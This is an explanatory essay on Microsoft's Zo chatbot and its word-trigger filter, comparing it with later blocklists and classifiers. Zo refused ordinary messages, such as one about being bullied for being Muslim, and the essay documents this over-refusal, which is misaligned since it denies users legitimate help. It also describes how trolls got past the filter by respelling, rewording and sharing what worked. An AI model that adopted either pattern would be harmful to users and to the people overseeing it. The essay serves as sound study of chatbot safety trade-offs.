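Fortune (2016) wrote the day after Tay's launch that Microsoft apparently had no automatic filters for particular terms, even racist labels and common swear words. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's later statement that it had done "a lot of filtering", and with the prepared replies about Eric Garner that Sinders described. Tay more likely had filters that missed a great deal. Zo's filters were certainly larger, but nobody has published the size of Tay's, so we can't say by how much.

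### Whether Zo talked about politics

Brinkman and Grudin seem to contradict themselves about politics. They list it with relationships, food and travel among the subjects on which Zo could "speak authentically", but in the next paragraph they include it with drugs and violence among the problematic subjects that the team pruned.

In journalists' tests, Zo repeatedly said that it didn't discuss politics, which supports the second passage. But Brinkman and Grudin also describe users who enjoyed raising controversial topics and prodding Zo until it took a position they disagreed with. Trolls also raised politics and sometimes got Zo to start engaging. The paper calls this a "point of weakness", which suggests that the team did not want Zo to engage.

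Both passages could be true if Zo avoided political words more reliably than political topics. Another constructed question, "should landlords be allowed to raise the rent whenever they like?", names no politician or party. If it matched nothing on the trigger list, a chat processor would have looked for similar questions from the forums, and any pair that had survived the pruning could have supplied an opinion.

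The team also kept adding triggers, so Zo may have discussed subjects in 2016 that it deflected by 2018. Or Brinkman and Grudin may have included politics in the first list only because people talk about it online. They don't date either statement, and without the trigger list or dated logs, nobody outside Microsoft can tell which explanation is right. The evidence shows that Microsoft wanted Zo to avoid politics and that Zo often did, but not that Zo never discussed it.

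## Harmless messages that Zo refused to discuss

When a user told Zo about being bullied for being Muslim, Zo refused to talk about religion. The journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported this and several similar refusals in Quartz in July 2018, after chatting with Zo on and off for more than a year. Her article is the best-documented public evidence that Zo refused to discuss harmless messages.

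### What the journalist tried

Stuart-Ulin talked to Zo on Facebook Messenger and Kik. Her screenshots date from about July 2017 and from May to July 2018. She found Zo fairly convincing on ordinary subjects. It usually responded warmly to a short sentence containing the word "mother", and it answered "I love pizza and ice cream" with remarks about food. But Zo refused to go on if she mentioned Jews, Arabs, Muslims or the Middle East, whatever else the message contained. For much of that time it even reacted badly to "Iraq" or "Iran" in a greeting.

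This was one person's informal test. Stuart-Ulin did not report how many messages she sent, how often she repeated each one or how she chose the examples. She was writing an opinion piece criticizing Zo's design, so she probably picked striking cases. Because the team kept changing the filter, two messages sent months apart may have been checked against different triggers.

We therefore can't tell from her examples how often Zo blocked harmless messages. They are good evidence that it blocked these particular ones, since she includes both her messages and Zo's replies. Microsoft did not dispute any of the examples in the statements Quartz printed.

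### Two pairs of messages

Stuart-Ulin told Zo, "I get bullied sometimes." Zo answered, "ugh, i hate that that's happening to you. what happened?" When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", Zo gave a canned refusal, such as saying it had no interest in chatting about religion or telling her to stop talking politics.

The two messages differ only in the words "for being Muslim", so those words are the most likely cause of the different reply. If Stuart-Ulin had compared the second message with a question about films, the difference could have come from the subject, the mood or the length. "For" and "being" are far too common to be triggers, which leaves "Muslim" as the likely one. Zo could give different replies to the same message, so the replies to a single pair might differ by chance, but she reports that triggers sent her down the same path every time.

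The two messages do not show whether Zo was avoiding Islam in particular or religion in general. The message "I get bullied sometimes for being Christian" could have tested this, but the article does not report trying it. Zo's reply about politics is odd in either case, because the message had not mentioned politics. Perhaps Zo used the same refusals for several subjects.

She also compared how Zo responded to mentions of Judaism and Christianity. When she told Zo that a song it had just sent her "played at my bar mitzvah" (the Jewish coming-of-age ceremony), Zo brushed her off. When she wrote "We have church on Sunday", Zo replied, "sure, but I have to go to work after."

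This comparison is weaker evidence because the bar mitzvah message is about a song at a past event, while the church message is about plans for the weekend. "This song played at my church" would have been a closer match. Still, nothing else in the bar mitzvah message looks like a plausible trigger, and the reply about church shows that Zo did not block every mention of religious life.

Stuart-Ulin also illustrates the limits of a trigger list with two sentences, "We're all Jews here" and "They're all Jews here". The first is probably a friendly remark among Jews, and the second could be anti-Semitic. A filter that looks only for "Jews" has to treat them alike. Checking the pronoun would help, but not always, since a visitor describing a synagogue might innocently say the second. Stuart-Ulin acknowledges that people can find the difference hard to judge too.

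### Who lost by it

Microsoft may not have intended to treat the religions differently. Stuart-Ulin noticed that trolls had used nearly all the subjects Zo refused against Tay. If staff added triggers mainly in response to abuse, the list would have filled up with words for the groups that trolls attacked most. Blocking "bar mitzvah" would also have disrupted few conversations, whereas people use "church" in street names and weekend plans.

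Whatever the reason, the result was unfair to users. A Christian teenager could mention going to church and get a friendly reply, but Zo would refuse to talk about a Jewish teenager's nerves before a bar mitzvah. Zo would not discuss the ordinary lives of the people trolls insulted most, so a filter that Microsoft justified partly as a way to be respectful could feel to them like another rejection.

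Such a rejection may have hurt some of Zo's most loyal users. Brinkman and Grudin found that about 5 percent of interested users came to Zo mainly for friendship. They averaged about twelve sessions each, compared with four for people who mainly wanted conversation. Many complained that their peers rejected or bullied them on social media, and some reacted intensely when Zo answered negatively. Users who came to talk about their feelings could leave or turn to subjects such as suicidal thoughts if Zo seemed to insult them or lack empathy.

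Brinkman and Grudin don't say how many of these users were Muslim or Jewish, or whether a block on religion ever caused such a reaction. They also had no information about the users' ages, although many seemed young to them. But it was normal for Zo to receive messages about being bullied, and Stuart-Ulin's test message resembles what these users wrote.

### What Microsoft said

A Microsoft spokesperson told Quartz that Zo was still an "incubation" meant to find out how social chatbots could help people. The spokesperson said Microsoft was doing this "safely and respectfully", which required "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation". This is a reasonable defence of having a filter after what had happened to Tay, but it doesn't explain why Zo refused to discuss a message from somebody who was being bullied.

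The spokesperson also said that Microsoft designed the AI "to have agency to make choices", guiding users towards topics it could discuss better. This description is generous, since a single word could trigger a canned response. The company added that training Zo required "sensitivity to a multiplicity of perspectives", and that it was continuing to refine Zo's boundaries and reduce bias.

Some refusals became milder shortly after Stuart-Ulin asked for comment. When she mentioned "Jews" or "Arabs", Zo began trying to change the subject, though it still left the conversation in the end. She saw no such change for the other triggers. Microsoft may have acted because of her questions, but the team was always updating Zo, so the timing could be a coincidence. Even after the change, a user could not have a conversation with Zo about being Jewish.

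Microsoft declined to say why Zo responded negatively to terms like "bar mitzvah", or whether it would ever be able to discuss these subjects. The company may have worried that explaining individual triggers would help trolls get around them, though trolls could already find triggers by trying words, as Stuart-Ulin had done, and a general account of how staff chose religious terms would have revealed little more.

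### The case for blocking too much

Zo's makers took a common approach in preferring a cautious list. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes the blocklist, a list of forbidden words or parts of words, as the standard way to keep chatbots from racist talk. O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research, but the paper is about chatbots in general and uses Zo as an example.

Darius Kazemi wrote a free blocklist for Twitter bots called wordfilter, which rejects any draft tweet that contains a forbidden string of letters. The first four letters of "Pakistan" are a slur against South Asians, and the first four of "homogenous" are a slur against gay people, so the filter blocks both words. Kazemi said he was "willing to lose a few words" like these to avoid false negatives. Chatroom moderators had run into the same problem years earlier, when their software turned "embarrassing"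 into "embarr***ing".

Many Twitter bots can sensibly use a filter that discards some harmless text, because a program that makes up random jokes can replace any the filter removes. Zo's block processors, however, acted on what users wrote. Refusing to discuss a user's remark that they are from Pakistan does more harm than discarding a joke.

Schlesinger and colleagues object even in the milder case, writing that Pakistan "isn't just a word" and that a bot that can never name it makes a whole country and its emigrants invisible. They call removing words a "partial solution" at best. People learn to avoid a slur because they come to know its history and respect those it has hurt, but a blocklist contains only the letters. They also point out that some people reclaim a slur and use it among themselves without contempt, so even an unmistakable slur doesn't always make a message abusive.

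They do not show that a chatbot would do better without a blocklist, and their argument is compatible with blocking a few words that are nearly always abusive. The argument is much stronger against blocking "Muslim" or "Pakistan", which people mostly use for ordinary purposes.

### How many blocks are right

The trade that Kazemi describes depends on how many harmless messages a filter blocks for each abusive one. One way to measure this is precision, the share of a filter's blocks that are correct:

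precision = abusive messages blocked ÷ all messages blocked

Suppose users send 100,000 messages that contain a listed word, and 2 percent of them are abusive. A word list would block all 100,000, including 98,000 harmless messages.

Suppose a safety classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, screens the same messages. It flags 90 percent of the abusive ones and, wrongly, 5 percent of the rest.

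| | Word list | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages blocked | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Abusive messages let through | 0 | 200 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 98,000 | 4,900 |
| All messages blocked | 100,000 | 6,700 |
| Precision | 2% | about 27% |

The classifier is much better for ordinary users, yet almost three quarters of the messages it blocks are harmless. Its error rate is only 5 percent, but there are 49 harmless messages for every abusive one, so it blocks more harmless messages by mistake than abusive ones correctly.

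Precision also depends on the share of messages that are abusive. If 20 percent were abusive, as they might be during a troll attack, the same classifier would block 18,000 messages correctly and 4,000 wrongly. Its precision would rise to about 82 percent, and the word list's precision would rise to 20 percent. A team that judges its filter by its performance during attacks will therefore overestimate its accuracy on ordinary days.

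A company can't choose a filter on precision alone, because precision doesn't count the abuse that gets through. In the first version of the example, the classifier spares 93,100 harmless messages and misses 200 abusive ones. The word list is the better choice only if missing one abusive message is worse than blocking about 465 harmless ones. Microsoft might have thought so after Tay, since one screenshot of an offensive reply could reach the newspapers, while a user who felt snubbed would probably close the app. But not every abusive message that gets past a filter produces an offensive reply, which makes the strict list harder to justify.

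Nobody has published such figures for Zo. Its parsers used the context of some ambiguous words, so it presumably handled words like "shoot" better than a word list alone would. But in Stuart-Ulin's examples, it treated "Muslim" and "bar mitzvah" as if context made no difference.

### A word list applied to the web

Blocklists are also used to filter the text that language models learn from, and researchers have measured what one such list removes. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a large collection of English web pages copied in April 2019. Its makers discarded every page that contained any entry on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting obscenities. Developers used C4 to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, two large language models of the time.

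*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the collection with a version that had gone through every step except the blocklist. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8 percent, but those documents held about 21 percent of the text, measured in words and punctuation marks. On average they were more than three times as long as the ones that remained, probably partly because a long document has more chances to include a listed word, and one was enough to remove all of it. In the same way, a longer message to Zo had more chances to include a word that made the filter reject all of it.

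To see what the list had filtered out, Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 removed documents and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Some others contained hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, religion, gaming and infant care.

The list affected some groups more than others. Among the identity words that Dodge and colleagues checked, those for sexual orientations, such as "gay" and "lesbian", were the most likely to appear in removed documents. They read a random sample of 50 documents with these words and judged that 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several were about subjects like same-sex marriage. If all the others deserved removal, the precision was about 78 percent for "lesbian" and 64 percent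 for "gay". This is far better than in the invented example, but the list still removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people. The sample is small, so these percentages are only rough estimates.

The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used an existing program to estimate which variety of English each document was in:

| Variety of English | Share of documents removed |
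|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The program's makers trained it on tweets whose locations they had matched to census data on race, so it may have misclassified many web pages. Dodge and colleagues also did not measure how many of the removed documents in each dialect were harmless. But a gap between 42 and 6 percent is hard to explain by misclassification alone, and the list contained a reclaimed slur that some Black speakers use in a friendly way.

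The researchers recommended against using blocklists to build collections of training text. They expected models trained on the filtered text to work worse for the people whose writing was missing, but they did not train any models to check. Their finding also concerns only how one company's filters treated text in 2019, and later developers have often used classifiers instead.

Classifiers have not necessarily ended the unfairness. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages from August 2024 and counted how many sentences naming well-known people each one removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2 percent of sentences naming Western women and 2.3 percent of those naming Western men. For people with origins in formerly colonised countries, the figures were 3 percent for women and 1.6 percent for men. The three classifiers each removed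 less than 1 percent for every group, but two of them still removed sentences naming women at more than twice the rate of those naming men.

Stranisci and Hardmeier did not check whether the removed sentences were abusive. Some of the gap may exist because people write more sexual abuse about women, in which case even a filter that made no mistakes would produce some gap. They also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters only vaguely, so outsiders often can't run this kind of test on the filters companies use.

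### Why taking a word off the list was not enough

Microsoft could have quickly removed "Muslim" from Zo's trigger list. A message about being bullied containing the word would then have gone to a chat processor, and the reply would have depended on the forum posts Zo found in its store. Schlesinger and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that chatbots of this generation would have handled such a message well.

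The first is the data. They argue that developers who do not think about whose conversations they collect will mostly collect the talk and interests of the majority. When they chatted with Zo, it recognised many electronica bands made up of white men but struggled with the names of Black hip-hop artists. They give no counts, so this is only an impression. The general point still fits Zo well, because a retrieval-based chatbot can only return the kinds of things people said in the conversations it has stored. If the forums contained more posts about Muslims than posts by Muslims, a search might easily have found an unfriendly reply.

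Schlesinger and colleagues also blame the field of language processing, which they say has concentrated on the form of sentences, such as word order, and neglected how people use them in a particular situation. In September 2017 they told Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with the music of First Nations, the country's indigenous peoples. Zo did not recognize the name, so they suggested looking it up. A few turns later Zo enthusiastically brought the group up again. They asked for its opinion, in a message with a typo, and Zo replied "Choctaw", an indigenous people from the southeastern United States.

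They suggest that Zo had linked the conversation to indigenous peoples and named one as though any would do. They found this disrespectful, as it would seem coming from a person. Their explanation is a guess, since they could not see how Zo formed the reply. A similar explanation is plausible, because Zo could reuse remembered keywords in later searches, and a word like "tribe" might have led it to an unrelated exchange about the Choctaw. In either case, Zo matched words without understanding that the question was about music.

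Their third reason is that neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, are hard to inspect and correct. They describe a medical program that learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. In the records, these patients seldom died, but only because hospitals treated them as emergencies. Researchers noticed the mistake in a simpler model whose rules they could read. They decided that the more accurate neural network was too dangerous to use, since it might have learned similar mistakes that they couldn't see.

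Opacity explains less about Zo's refusals than the other two reasons do. Anyone at Microsoft with access to the trigger list could presumably have found "bar mitzvah" and deleted it. Opacity matters more for the replies Zo would have given once the block was gone, because those would have come from a learned model, which is harder to correct.

Schlesinger and colleagues propose paying people to collect many kinds of conversation about race, including family talk, history and replies to racist remarks. They also suggest chatbots with narrower expertise that hand over a conversation when it leaves their field, and neural networks that developers can adjust more easily. They tested none of these ideas. Better data was the most practical suggestion for Zo because it could have given the program a decent reply to retrieve. Collecting it would have cost far more than writing a list of forbidden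 words, and Microsoft would still have had to check which of the 80 million older exchanges Zo might return instead.

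## Offensive replies and attacks that the filter did not stop

In early July 2017, Zo answered a reporter's question about healthcare by calling the Quran "very violent". At about the same time, Stuart-Ulin took her first screenshots of Zo refusing harmless messages. The filter could therefore block a user's friendly mention of Islam while letting through an unprompted insult to the religion.

### The Quran and bin Laden

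Zo called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to Alex Kantrowitz of BuzzFeed News, in an exchange reproduced by Neowin. Kantrowitz typed the name "Sarah palin", and Zo gave its canned response about the awful things people say when they talk politics. He then asked, "What do you think about healthcare?" Zo replied, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent."

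The remark was a reply to a question, although BGR (2017) called it unprompted. Zo's block processors examined the question and evidently found nothing in it to block.

Kantrowitz also sent Zo just Osama bin Laden's name. Zo answered that years of intelligence work "under more than one administration" had led to his capture. American forces had killed him, not captured him, but the reply is hardly offensive. At most it takes a mild political position by sharing the credit between two presidents. It mainly shows a gap in the filter, which Palin's name triggered and bin Laden's did not.

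Zo had done better in a test seven months earlier. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*, Zo refused to discuss Brexit, Black Lives Matter, whether Donald Trump was racist or whether Hillary Clinton was a crook. Each subject has a name or slogan that staff could easily put on a list. "Healthcare" is harder to filter because, although Americans were arguing bitterly about it in 2017, nurses and patients also use the word when they talk about their day.

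Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that such replies were rare and that it had acted to eliminate them. It said the problem was that they wouldn't encourage someone to keep chatting. That is an odd standard for judging an insult to a religion, because some users would have enjoyed the insult. Brinkman and Grudin describe far-right trolls who got excited whenever Zo seemed racist.

Offensive replies may well have been rare. Kantrowitz went straight to political subjects, where bad replies were most likely, and one conversation can't establish a rate. But Zo took part in about 100 million exchanges over its lifetime. If only one reply in 100,000 was offensive, Zo still sent about a thousand of them.

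### How a harmless question could produce the reply

Microsoft never explained where the remark about the Quran came from, but it told BuzzFeed News that it had drawn Zo's personality from publicly available conversations and "some private chats", without saying whose. Most likely, somebody once wrote the remark in a discussion of Islam and Zo retrieved it. The phrase about practising peacefully fits a religion but not healthcare, and the misspelling "quaran" looks like a person's typing.

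This is an inference, but Zo could also generate replies, and a neural network trained on conversations can reproduce the opinions and spelling mistakes in them.

If Zo did retrieve the remark, the search must have matched Kantrowitz's question to one about something else. "What do you think about healthcare?" has six words, and "What do you think about Islam?" shares five of them. Search engines usually give more weight to rare words, which say more about the subject. Suppose a simple search gives one point for each common word that two messages share and ten points for "healthcare":

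| Stored message | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Healthcare costs too much" | healthcare | 10 |
| "What do you think about Islam?" | what, do, you, think, about | 5 |

The search would pick the message about costs, and Zo would stay on the subject. But Zo's team had removed political material from the index. If that included most exchanges about healthcare, the question about Islam could have become the best match left. The removal might then have helped cause the reply, though nobody outside Microsoft can check this.

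The team's pruning had also missed the remark, perhaps because an automatic search for "Quran" does not find "quaran". A list of abusive words would not have helped, since the remark contains none. This reply illustrates Schlesinger and colleagues' argument that developers cannot cut racism out of a chatbot by deleting words. To stop it, Microsoft would have needed to check Zo's reply before sending it, as well as the user's message. Even then, a check that only matched words would have had to include the misspelling.

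The bin Laden reply was much easier to prevent. His name was the whole message, so one more trigger would have been enough.

### Complaints about Windows

Later that month Zo embarrassed Microsoft by criticizing Windows, a subject the filter did not block. NTD reports that when a user asked whether Windows 10 was good, Zo answered with an old joke about bugs and features. When the user asked why, Zo called the system "Windows latest attempt at Spyware", meaning software that secretly collects information about its user. The technology site Slashdot found the exchange, and a journalist at Tech Insider verified it.

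Zo told another user that it didn't want Windows 10 because it was used to Windows 7. Neowin adds that Zo often said, "I run Windows 10 on my Gaming PC". A chatbot has no gaming PC, and these replies sound like different computer owners on a forum. This is good evidence that Zo was repeating things people had written.

These replies amused the press but did no real harm, and blocking every criticism of Microsoft's products would have made the chatbot duller. But they show how hard it is to list embarrassing subjects in advance, since staff expecting questions about Hitler had little reason to worry about one about an operating system.

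Microsoft may have added a rule about Windows after the story spread. When The Epoch Times asked about Windows 10, Zo said it "kinda gets old talking about the family biz all the time", which sounds like a line by the writing staff. NTD concluded that Microsoft had rewritten Zo to avoid the topic. Yet when The Epoch Times asked about Windows XP, Zo replied, "Best Windows yet." If there was a new rule, it probably covered Windows 10 but not all of Windows. Zo could also give different answers to the same question, so a single test doesn't prove that anything had changed.

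### Six days of trolling

Neither user needed much effort to get these replies, but other people worked hard to make Zo say something terrible. Brinkman and Grudin describe a six-day attack organised on 4chan and 8chan, a similar forum. Zo's analysts tagged more than 900 participants as trolls. Together they sent almost 200,000 messages, or about 220 each. That was about 23 messages a minute, or about 30 percent of Zo's average traffic.

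The monitors noticed the attack when "Tay" suddenly grew in their word cloud. They did not have to predict which word the attackers would use, but a word cloud shows only what many people are typing, so it would not reveal a lone troll with a clever question or a reporter who asks about healthcare.

The word cloud changed as the trolls tried different approaches. At the height of the attack, several of its largest words were insults to ethnic groups or parts of such insults. Brinkman and Grudin write that some trolls had found weaknesses in the filter and shared them, so at least some hostile messages must have got past it. They don't report how many did, or how often Zo gave an offensive reply.

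Trolls typically began with provocative subjects such as drugs, politics and race. When Zo engaged with one of them instead of deflecting, they tried variations to get the worst reply they could. They respelled words or reworded the question to get around the block processors, and they often pretended to be ordinary users. Those in organised groups reported what worked so that others could join in. The Zo team watched for the new terms and blocked them while the chatbot was running.

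Trolls had two advantages over the filter. They could easily recognise Zo's deflections, so they knew at once when an attempt had failed and could change it. They also needed only a few successes, and a filter that caught 99.9 percent of 200,000 hostile messages would still miss 200, any of which might draw an offensive reply that a troll could screenshot.

Slurs are especially hard to block when users replace them with common words. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of 4chan's board /pol/, reports that users there began a campaign in September 2016 to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies, including Google, after Google announced machine-learning tools against trolling. A team can safely add a misspelled slur to a trigger list, but adding "Google" would also block harmless messages that mention the company or its search engine. The campaign was not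 aimed at Zo, and Brinkman and Grudin do not say whether Zo's trolls used the same code.

Brinkman and Grudin say the team fought off the six-day attack with its blocking tools, but the trolls might soon have left anyway. In the September campaign, use of "google" on /pol/ rose to more than five times its normal rate on the first day, and the burst had died down four days later. That the attack stopped after six days is therefore weak evidence that the blocking tools stopped it. A count of offensive replies before and after each new block would be much better evidence, but Microsoft has not published one.

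In July 2017, Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempts to corrupt Zo. Brinkman and Grudin describe the trolls' attack but don't date it, so it may have come later. Alternatively, the spokesperson may not have known about the attack, or may have used "corrupt" to mean changing Zo permanently, which the trolls apparently couldn't do.

Mind Matters (2018) quotes Lauren Kunze, the head of Pandorabots, as saying that 4chan users had organised several attempts to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku and failed. She credited the company's rule that a person must approve whatever users teach a bot. Her account is plausible, though she was describing her own company's product. The rule protects a bot from being corrupted by what users teach it, so it would have done little for Zo, whose main problem was bad replies from material it already had.

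### Whom the filter caught

Trolls outside that attack also used Zo. In Brinkman and Grudin's study of 2,000 users, trolls were about 16 percent of those who showed any interest in Zo, or about 12 percent if we include people who tried it briefly and left.

Classifying the users was difficult, even with their complete chat logs. Analysts first sorted notes on users' behaviour into seven main motivations: conversation, testing, skills, companionship, sexual talk, trolling and abuse. Three judges chosen at random from a panel then classified each user. If they disagreed, the team added judges one at a time, up to a total of seven. The first three agreed on only 20 percent of users, and 30 percent of users needed six or seven judges. The panel never reached a majority on 133 users.

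Trolls caused some of this disagreement. They looked most like testers, who ask a chatbot strange questions to find out what it can do. Some trolls also chatted pleasantly for a while, and Brinkman and Grudin suggest these were trying to earn Zo's trust, or perhaps taking a break. A filter that checks one message at a time will make many mistakes if several people can read a user's whole history and still disagree about whether it is trolling.

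Trolls triggered blocks less often than users who raged at Zo or wanted sex or romance from it. Those users mostly had no reason to hide what they were saying. Angry users typed ordinary swear words in capitals, which a trigger list catches easily.

A low block rate can mean that a user behaves well or that he evades the filter well. To tell these apart, one needs the filter's recall, the share of harmful messages that it catches:

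recall = harmful messages blocked ÷ all harmful messages

Suppose a troll and a raging user each send Zo 100 messages, and the filter makes no false positives:

| | Troll | Raging user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 40 | 80 |
| Harmful messages blocked | 10 | 72 |
| Share of all messages blocked | 10% | 72% |
| Recall | 25% | 90% |
| Harmful messages let through | 30 | 8 |

Almost four times as many of the troll's harmful messages get through, even though he looks like the lesser problem when judged by blocks alone. These numbers are invented. Brinkman and Grudin report how often different groups set off blocks but not how many harmful messages the filter missed, so nobody can calculate the filter's actual recall.

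The finding still suggests that the filter worked best against users who posed the least threat to Microsoft. People who swore at Zo in private chats usually wanted to let off steam, while trolls wanted screenshots that would embarrass the company, so they had a reason to learn how to avoid a block.

The filter was still of some use against trolls. Tay's users needed only the phrase "repeat after me", while Zo's had to experiment, share their findings and start again when the team blocked them. Zo also ran for more than two years without a scandal on Tay's scale, probably in part because of the filter, though Microsoft had made other changes too.

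### The suicide helpline

Trolls also abused one of Zo's safety features. When a user expressed suicidal intentions, Zo offered a link to a helpline. Brinkman and Grudin report that trolls pretended to be in distress to "swat" people, which means sending emergency services to someone's home on a false report. Microsoft had to discontinue the service.

They do not explain how a link led to these false calls. Presumably the trolls gave the helpline another person's details. If so, the trolls could have contacted a helpline without Zo. Withdrawing the link stopped Microsoft's chatbot from helping to cause false calls, but it is hard to know how many calls this prevented.

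A better filter could not easily have solved this problem, because a troll pretending to be suicidal could send the same words as a suicidal teenager. The offer was useful only if Zo made it every time it received those words. Checking whether someone was sincere would have taken time, and a wrong guess could have led to a death.

Users who needed the link lost the most when it was withdrawn. Brinkman and Grudin do not say what Zo offered them afterwards or how many people had followed the link while it was available.

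### What it cost to keep up

Brinkman and Grudin thought the trolls did little damage to the world but were expensive for Microsoft. Part of the expense was monitoring. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness, whereas the attackers were unpaid and could stop whenever they got bored.

Once people could send Zo pictures, analysts needed special training to deal with the explicit ones. The monitoring team eventually distinguished twelve kinds of troll.

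Several parts of the job could explain the harm to employees' mental health, though Brinkman and Grudin do not describe that harm or say how many people suffered it. Staff had to read abuse and study the communities that produced it. Far-right trolls threatened to identify Microsoft employees and publish their personal information. The team also had to decide what Zo should say to people who asked about drugs, domestic violence or their own bodies, and found it hard to impose moral judgements on these users.

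A company could save some of this effort by tolerating more abuse in private chats. Brinkman and Grudin note that this would make sense if people who act out in private then behave better in the real world, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether they do.

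## Topic avoidance with classifiers and trained refusals

In 2017, while Microsoft was extending Zo's trigger list, university teams were building chatbots for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon contest in which customers chat with the entries through the company's voice assistant. These chatbots had to avoid many of the same subjects, and the teams also began with word lists. Developers later turned to classifiers, and then to large language models trained to refuse. The newer methods take more account of context, but they still block some harmless messages.

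### Word lists with exceptions

The University of Edinburgh's chatbot, Edina, deflected much as Zo did. When a message contained a listed word, hand-written rules triggered a canned response such as "This kind of talk makes me uncomfortable, let's talk about something else" (Krause, Damonte and colleagues, *Edina*, 2017). Other rules steered Edina away from politics. If a user mentioned suicide, cancer or the death of someone close, Edina suggested a helpline where it could.

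Edina's team probably had less offensive material to remove than Zo's, because they paid people online to write its stored replies instead of taking them from public forums. Each person wrote both sides of an imaginary conversation, mostly about films, music or American football, and the team collected about 24,000 conversations for just under $18,000. At that price, Schlesinger and colleagues' later proposal to pay for conversations about race looks affordable, at least on a small scale. But people may find it much easier to write both sides of a good conversation about a film than about racism.

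By 2021 the contest's rules required teams to filter messages on twelve subjects, including politics, religion, law, finance and medicine. The University of Texas at Dallas compiled a long trigger list for its chatbot, CASPR, and found that it blocked far too much. Users became frustrated when CASPR refused to go on because they had mentioned James Bond, since a bond is also a financial product. Basu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CASPR*, write that they therefore worked mainly on loosening the filter. They made three exceptions:

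- They went through recorded conversations and listed harmless phrases that the filter should ignore, such as "share", "oh my god" and "Chinese food".
- They treated a name as a single unit, so that "Bond" in "James Bond" no longer matched the financial term.
- They trained a classifier to recognise factual questions and let all of those through.

These exceptions were sensible but incomplete. The name-recognition program found only 63 percent of the film titles in a test, so CASPR would still have blocked some innocent remarks about films. Letting factual questions through is safe only if the chatbot answers them correctly, and Tay denied the Holocaust when asked whether it happened. Basu and colleagues do not report how many wrong blocks the exceptions prevented.

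### Learning topics from Reddit

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook tried to recognise sensitive topics without listing their words. They added filters to BlenderBot, a chatbot that had learned to compose its own replies largely from 1.5 billion examples of Reddit discussion. They chose five subjects to avoid: politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships.

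Paying people to label millions of messages would have been expensive, so the team relied on Reddit's division of discussions into forums. They listed forums about each subject and labeled every thread in them with that subject, such as politics. Threads from all other forums served as examples of safe subjects. This method is cheap, and developers can repeat it as the news changes, but the labels are rough because people in a religion forum sometimes talk about football, and vice versa.

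To test the classifier, the team asked pairs of paid workers to chat about one of the five subjects, producing 131 conversations. The table shows how often the classifier's labels were right (precision) and how much of each subject it caught (recall).

| Subject | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 88% | 89% |
| Religion | 88% | 87% |
| Drugs | 89% | 80% |
| Medical advice | 82% | 71% |
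| Sex and relationships | 78% | 32% |

The classifier did well on politics and religion but missed two thirds of the messages about sex and relationships, probably because the sexual forums it was trained on contained little that resembled two strangers discussing dating. The precision figures are also higher than they would be in ordinary use, because every conversation in the test was about one of the five subjects, whereas most ordinary messages are about something else.

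The team also ran a safety classifier, trained to recognise offensive language, on the same conversations, and it flagged fewer than 10 percent of the messages. It may have missed some offensive ones, but most of what these people said about politics, religion and other such topics was evidently inoffensive, and a perfect topic filter would still have blocked all of it.

### What changing the subject did

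The classifiers checked both the user's message and the reply BlenderBot was about to send. A topic classifier used this way might well have caught Zo's remark about the Quran, despite the misspelling.

When a classifier flagged something, the chatbot asked whether the user wanted to talk about something else and suggested a random topic from 1,087 that the team considered safe. When one user said he made fun of old people, the chatbot suggested talking about the singer Gary Numan.

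To measure safety, Xu and colleagues had each version of BlenderBot write the next reply in 180 conversations where people had tried to goad a chatbot into saying something offensive. Three people judged whether each reply was acceptable. To measure engagingness, the team had other people compare ordinary conversations with two versions and choose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. The team also counted how often each version changed the subject in the ordinary conversations.

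| Filter | Acceptable replies under attack | Preferred to unfiltered version | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Topic classifier | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Safety and topic classifiers | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
| Safety classifier trained on attacks | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Safety classifier trained on attacks, and topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

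Topic avoidance helped, but it was the least effective filter in the table and the only one that made people clearly prefer the unfiltered chatbot. The other differences in preference were small enough to be due to chance. The team therefore preferred safety classifiers for a chatbot in actual use.

The evidence that topic avoidance bores people is weaker than it looks from the 37 percent figure. The version with both the ordinary safety classifier and the topic classifier changed the subject just as often, yet people liked it as much as the unfiltered one, and Xu and colleagues could not explain why. In the last column, the rate of subject changes falls from 8.0 percent for the topic classifier alone to 4.8 percent when the team combined it with the classifier trained on attacks, even though adding a second filter can't make a chatbot change the subject less often in the same conversation.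 The people testing the two versions must have talked about different things, so differences of a few percentage points in that column may mean little.

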